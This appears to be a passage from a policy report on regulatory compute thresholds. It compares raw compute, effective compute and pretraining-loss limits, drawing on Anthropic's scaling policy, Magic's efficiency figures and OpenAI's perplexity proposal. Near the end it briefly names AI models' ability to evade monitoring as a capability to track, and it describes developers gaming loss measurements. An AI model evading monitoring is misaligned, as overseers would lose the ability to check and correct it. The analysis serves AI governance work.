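To measure effective compute, researchers train several models with a reference recipe, using more compute each time, and fit a curve to their losses. Suppose the reference models reach a loss of 2.00 with 10²² operations, 1.78 with 10²³ and 1.59 with 10²⁴. A new model that reaches 1.59 with 10²³ operations has an effective compute of 10²⁴, so its recipe is ten times as efficient as the reference.

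Small errors in the loss produce large errors in effective compute. On this curve, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so a 1% error in the loss changes the effective compute by about 22%. With an exponent of 0.02, which may be closer to the truth for large runs, the change is about 64%. Both are much larger than the 8% of effective compute that Nemotron 3 Ultra may have lost by training in 4-bit precision.

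### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic has used effective compute to decide when to test its own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed to train without any improvements in technique, and suggested tracking it by loss on a test set, but didn't specify a reference recipe.

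This left room for dispute. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it stated that the model had not crossed the fourfold trigger, although it did much better than its predecessor on coding tasks. Outside commentators asked whether the trigger was too high, and disagreed about what it measured. The disagreement is easiest to see with three hypothetical models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) |
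|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 20N | 120N² |
| B | N/3 | 180N | 360N² |
| C | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² |

Models A and B perform about equally well, because B is small and trains on far more data than the best balance of model size and data would require. On one reading, effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by a gain for better methods. B then has three times the effective compute of A, and C has three times that of B, so neither step reaches the fourfold trigger. On the other reading, effective compute depends only on performance. B then has about the same effective compute as A, and C has nine times as much as B.

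Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) supports the second reading. It defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times as much training compute. It also compares each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so a developer can't avoid the trigger by making several small increases. But the policy describes the measurement as "an open research question". Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it required a new assessment after six months of such improvements.

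A company can use an unsettled definition of effective compute in its own policy because the company decides how to apply it. A legal threshold would need a definition that a regulator and a reluctant developer would apply in the same way.

### Seventeen days of progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods raise the value of an operation about sixfold a year. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests.

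The table compares that rate with several effects of precision and of changes to the rules.

| Change | Factor | Time for sixfold yearly gains to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit training, weight of 0.92 | 1.09 | 17 days |
| 4-bit training, weight of 0.74 | 1.35 | 2 months |
| 4-bit training, weight of 0.48 | 2.1 | 5 months |
| Bit-length discount for a run entirely in 4 bits | 4 | 9 months |
| Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | 10 | 15 months |

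The exact rate doesn't affect the conclusion much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as an example. If that were the yearly rate, better methods would still make up for an 8% loss in about four weeks.

The two effects also work in opposite directions. Suppose lawmakers base a threshold on the 16-bit methods of their day. A year later, at the sixfold rate, a 4-bit operation with a weight of 0.92 would be equivalent to about 5.5 of those original 16-bit operations. Counting it as one operation would already be too low, and counting it as a quarter would take the total even further from the model's capability.

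### Capable models below the thresholds

Kaplan said that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, many of them well below, which confirms that a raw count misses important models. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The statement covers only most of the year's models. The largest ones, such as Claude Fable, could have used more compute, according to a reply in backslashN's thread. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

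A smaller company reports even larger gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) states that the US start-up matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. That run took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations and cost about $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports that this model beat every open base model on Magic's loss tests.

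The larger run used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations by raw count, a sixth of the EU threshold. If DeepSeek's recipe is the reference, the 48-fold gain that Magic measured on private code would put the run's effective compute at about 7.7 × 10²⁵. An effective-compute threshold of 10²⁵ would easily cover the model, but no method of weighting operations by precision would bring its count close to 10²⁵.

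These are Magic's own figures, and the company has an interest in looking efficient, but they help to separate the effect of precision from that of other methods. Magic counts operations by the 6ND formula, so every operation counts equally. It first made its low-precision training as good as 32-bit training, then gained efficiency through tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It reports a 47-fold advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra on private code. If 4-bit training reduced the value of Nemotron's operations by 8%, precision accounts for a factor of only 1.09 of that advantage.

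### Does the case for raw compute still hold?

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but they still prefer raw compute as an initial filter because regulators can obtain it easily and early. Writing in 2024, they expected that efficiency gains might weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually. A sixfold gain each year is hard to call gradual, so their case for raw compute now depends more on their practical objections to effective compute.

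The choice of reference recipe is a serious problem. On mathematical reasoning, Magic reports a 127-fold compute advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro but only a 15-fold advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra. A Magic run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have an effective compute of 1.3 × 10²⁶ with DeepSeek's recipe as the reference, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ with Nemotron's. Only the first is above 10²⁶. A regulator could choose one public recipe as the reference, but that choice would determine which models the law covered.

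The choice of test matters nearly as much. Here are Magic's reported gains over DeepSeek V4 Pro on different kinds of text:

| Test text | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 21 times |
| Physics papers | 29 times |
| Private code | 48 times |
| Computer science papers | 120 times |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 times |

Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and it chose its training data accordingly. A single average over these tests would hide the differences between subjects and would depend on how much weight the regulator gave each one. The figure for code might be the most relevant to a law about cyberattacks, but none of these figures would be much use for a law about biological weapons.

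Efficiency gains can also change with the size of a run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations but by 4 times at 10²⁵. A developer who measured the gain on small models would report an effective compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ for a run of 10²⁵ operations, when the true figure was 4 × 10²⁵. Measuring on small models can also overstate the gain, since Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones.

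This makes effective compute hard to know before training. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller runs, but the forecast depends on assumptions they choose themselves. The 6ND estimate of raw compute requires only the planned number of parameters and tokens. A cloud company can also check raw compute against its billing records, which contain no information about loss.

Effective compute also becomes harder to estimate as the reference recipe ages. After three years of sixfold annual gains, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have an effective compute of about 2 × 10²⁸. Nobody would have trained a model that large with the old recipe, so the regulator would have to extend the curve far beyond the data. Updating the recipe would avoid this but would change what the threshold meant.

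Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to effective compute than it was in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in late 2026 even though this helped competitors, and a regulator could receive such figures in confidence.

Heim and Koessler's preference for raw compute as a first filter is still sound, but regulators could use industry-wide estimates of efficiency to decide when to lower a raw threshold. A rough average is accurate enough for that purpose, and no developer's legal duties would depend on a disputed calculation for its own model.

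### Limits on pretraining loss

Developers are now discussing the more direct approach of setting limits on loss itself. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

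A loss limit works much like a limit on effective compute. In the earlier example, a minimum loss of 1.59 is equivalent to a maximum of 10²⁴ reference operations. A loss limit needs no reference recipe, and it accounts for precision, better data and better architectures without separate adjustments.

Effective compute would also reflect sudden progress in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

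Comparing developers is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 2, a model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 1 per token, while one that splits it into four has a loss of 0.5. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic already does, removes this difference.

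Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

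Other evidence supports this objection. On Ho and colleagues' separate scale, o1 scored 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o, nearly as much as the frontier gained in a typical year (0.55). On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy team, estimated that o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have registered little of the progress in those years, and effective compute has the same gap if it is calculated from pretraining loss.

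Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A capable model that can never output the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, although it has lost almost nothing of value. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler change to the training data or objective. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and briefly train the model further to reveal hidden abilities, which is much more work than checking a count of operations.

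A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated training tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

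Larsen and colleagues worry instead that capabilities could jump if a limit ends or a company breaks it, because developers can keep discovering better methods under the limit without using them in large runs. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay provides more time, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.

That concern applies mainly to limits that stop training. A threshold that only triggers testing and reporting doesn't keep developers from using their best methods, so it creates no comparable backlog. But the problems with reinforcement learning and manipulation would remain if a law used loss to decide which developers had to report.

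### Lowering the number

The simpler remedy is to keep counting operations and lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large AI developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds.

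A threshold of 10²⁵ operations risks burdening smaller developers, since that many operations in NVFP4 already cost less than $7 million. Heim and Koessler also warn that a fixed threshold will cover more developers with few resources as training gets cheaper.

But a law can protect small companies without a high compute threshold. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic's recommendation is also limited to large developers. A revenue test can miss a dangerous model trained by a small company, so legislators could ask small developers above 10²⁵ operations for just a short notification and basic test results.

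Lowering the threshold once won't be enough. If methods improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, and Magic's larger run would still be below 10²⁵. Regulators would need to review the threshold regularly and have the power to designate capable models that fall below it.

A discount for low precision would undo much of the effect of lowering the threshold. If lawmakers lowered it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations but also switched from counting all operations equally to weighting them by bit length, the limit for a developer working entirely in 4 bits would fall by a factor of only 2.5, instead of ten.
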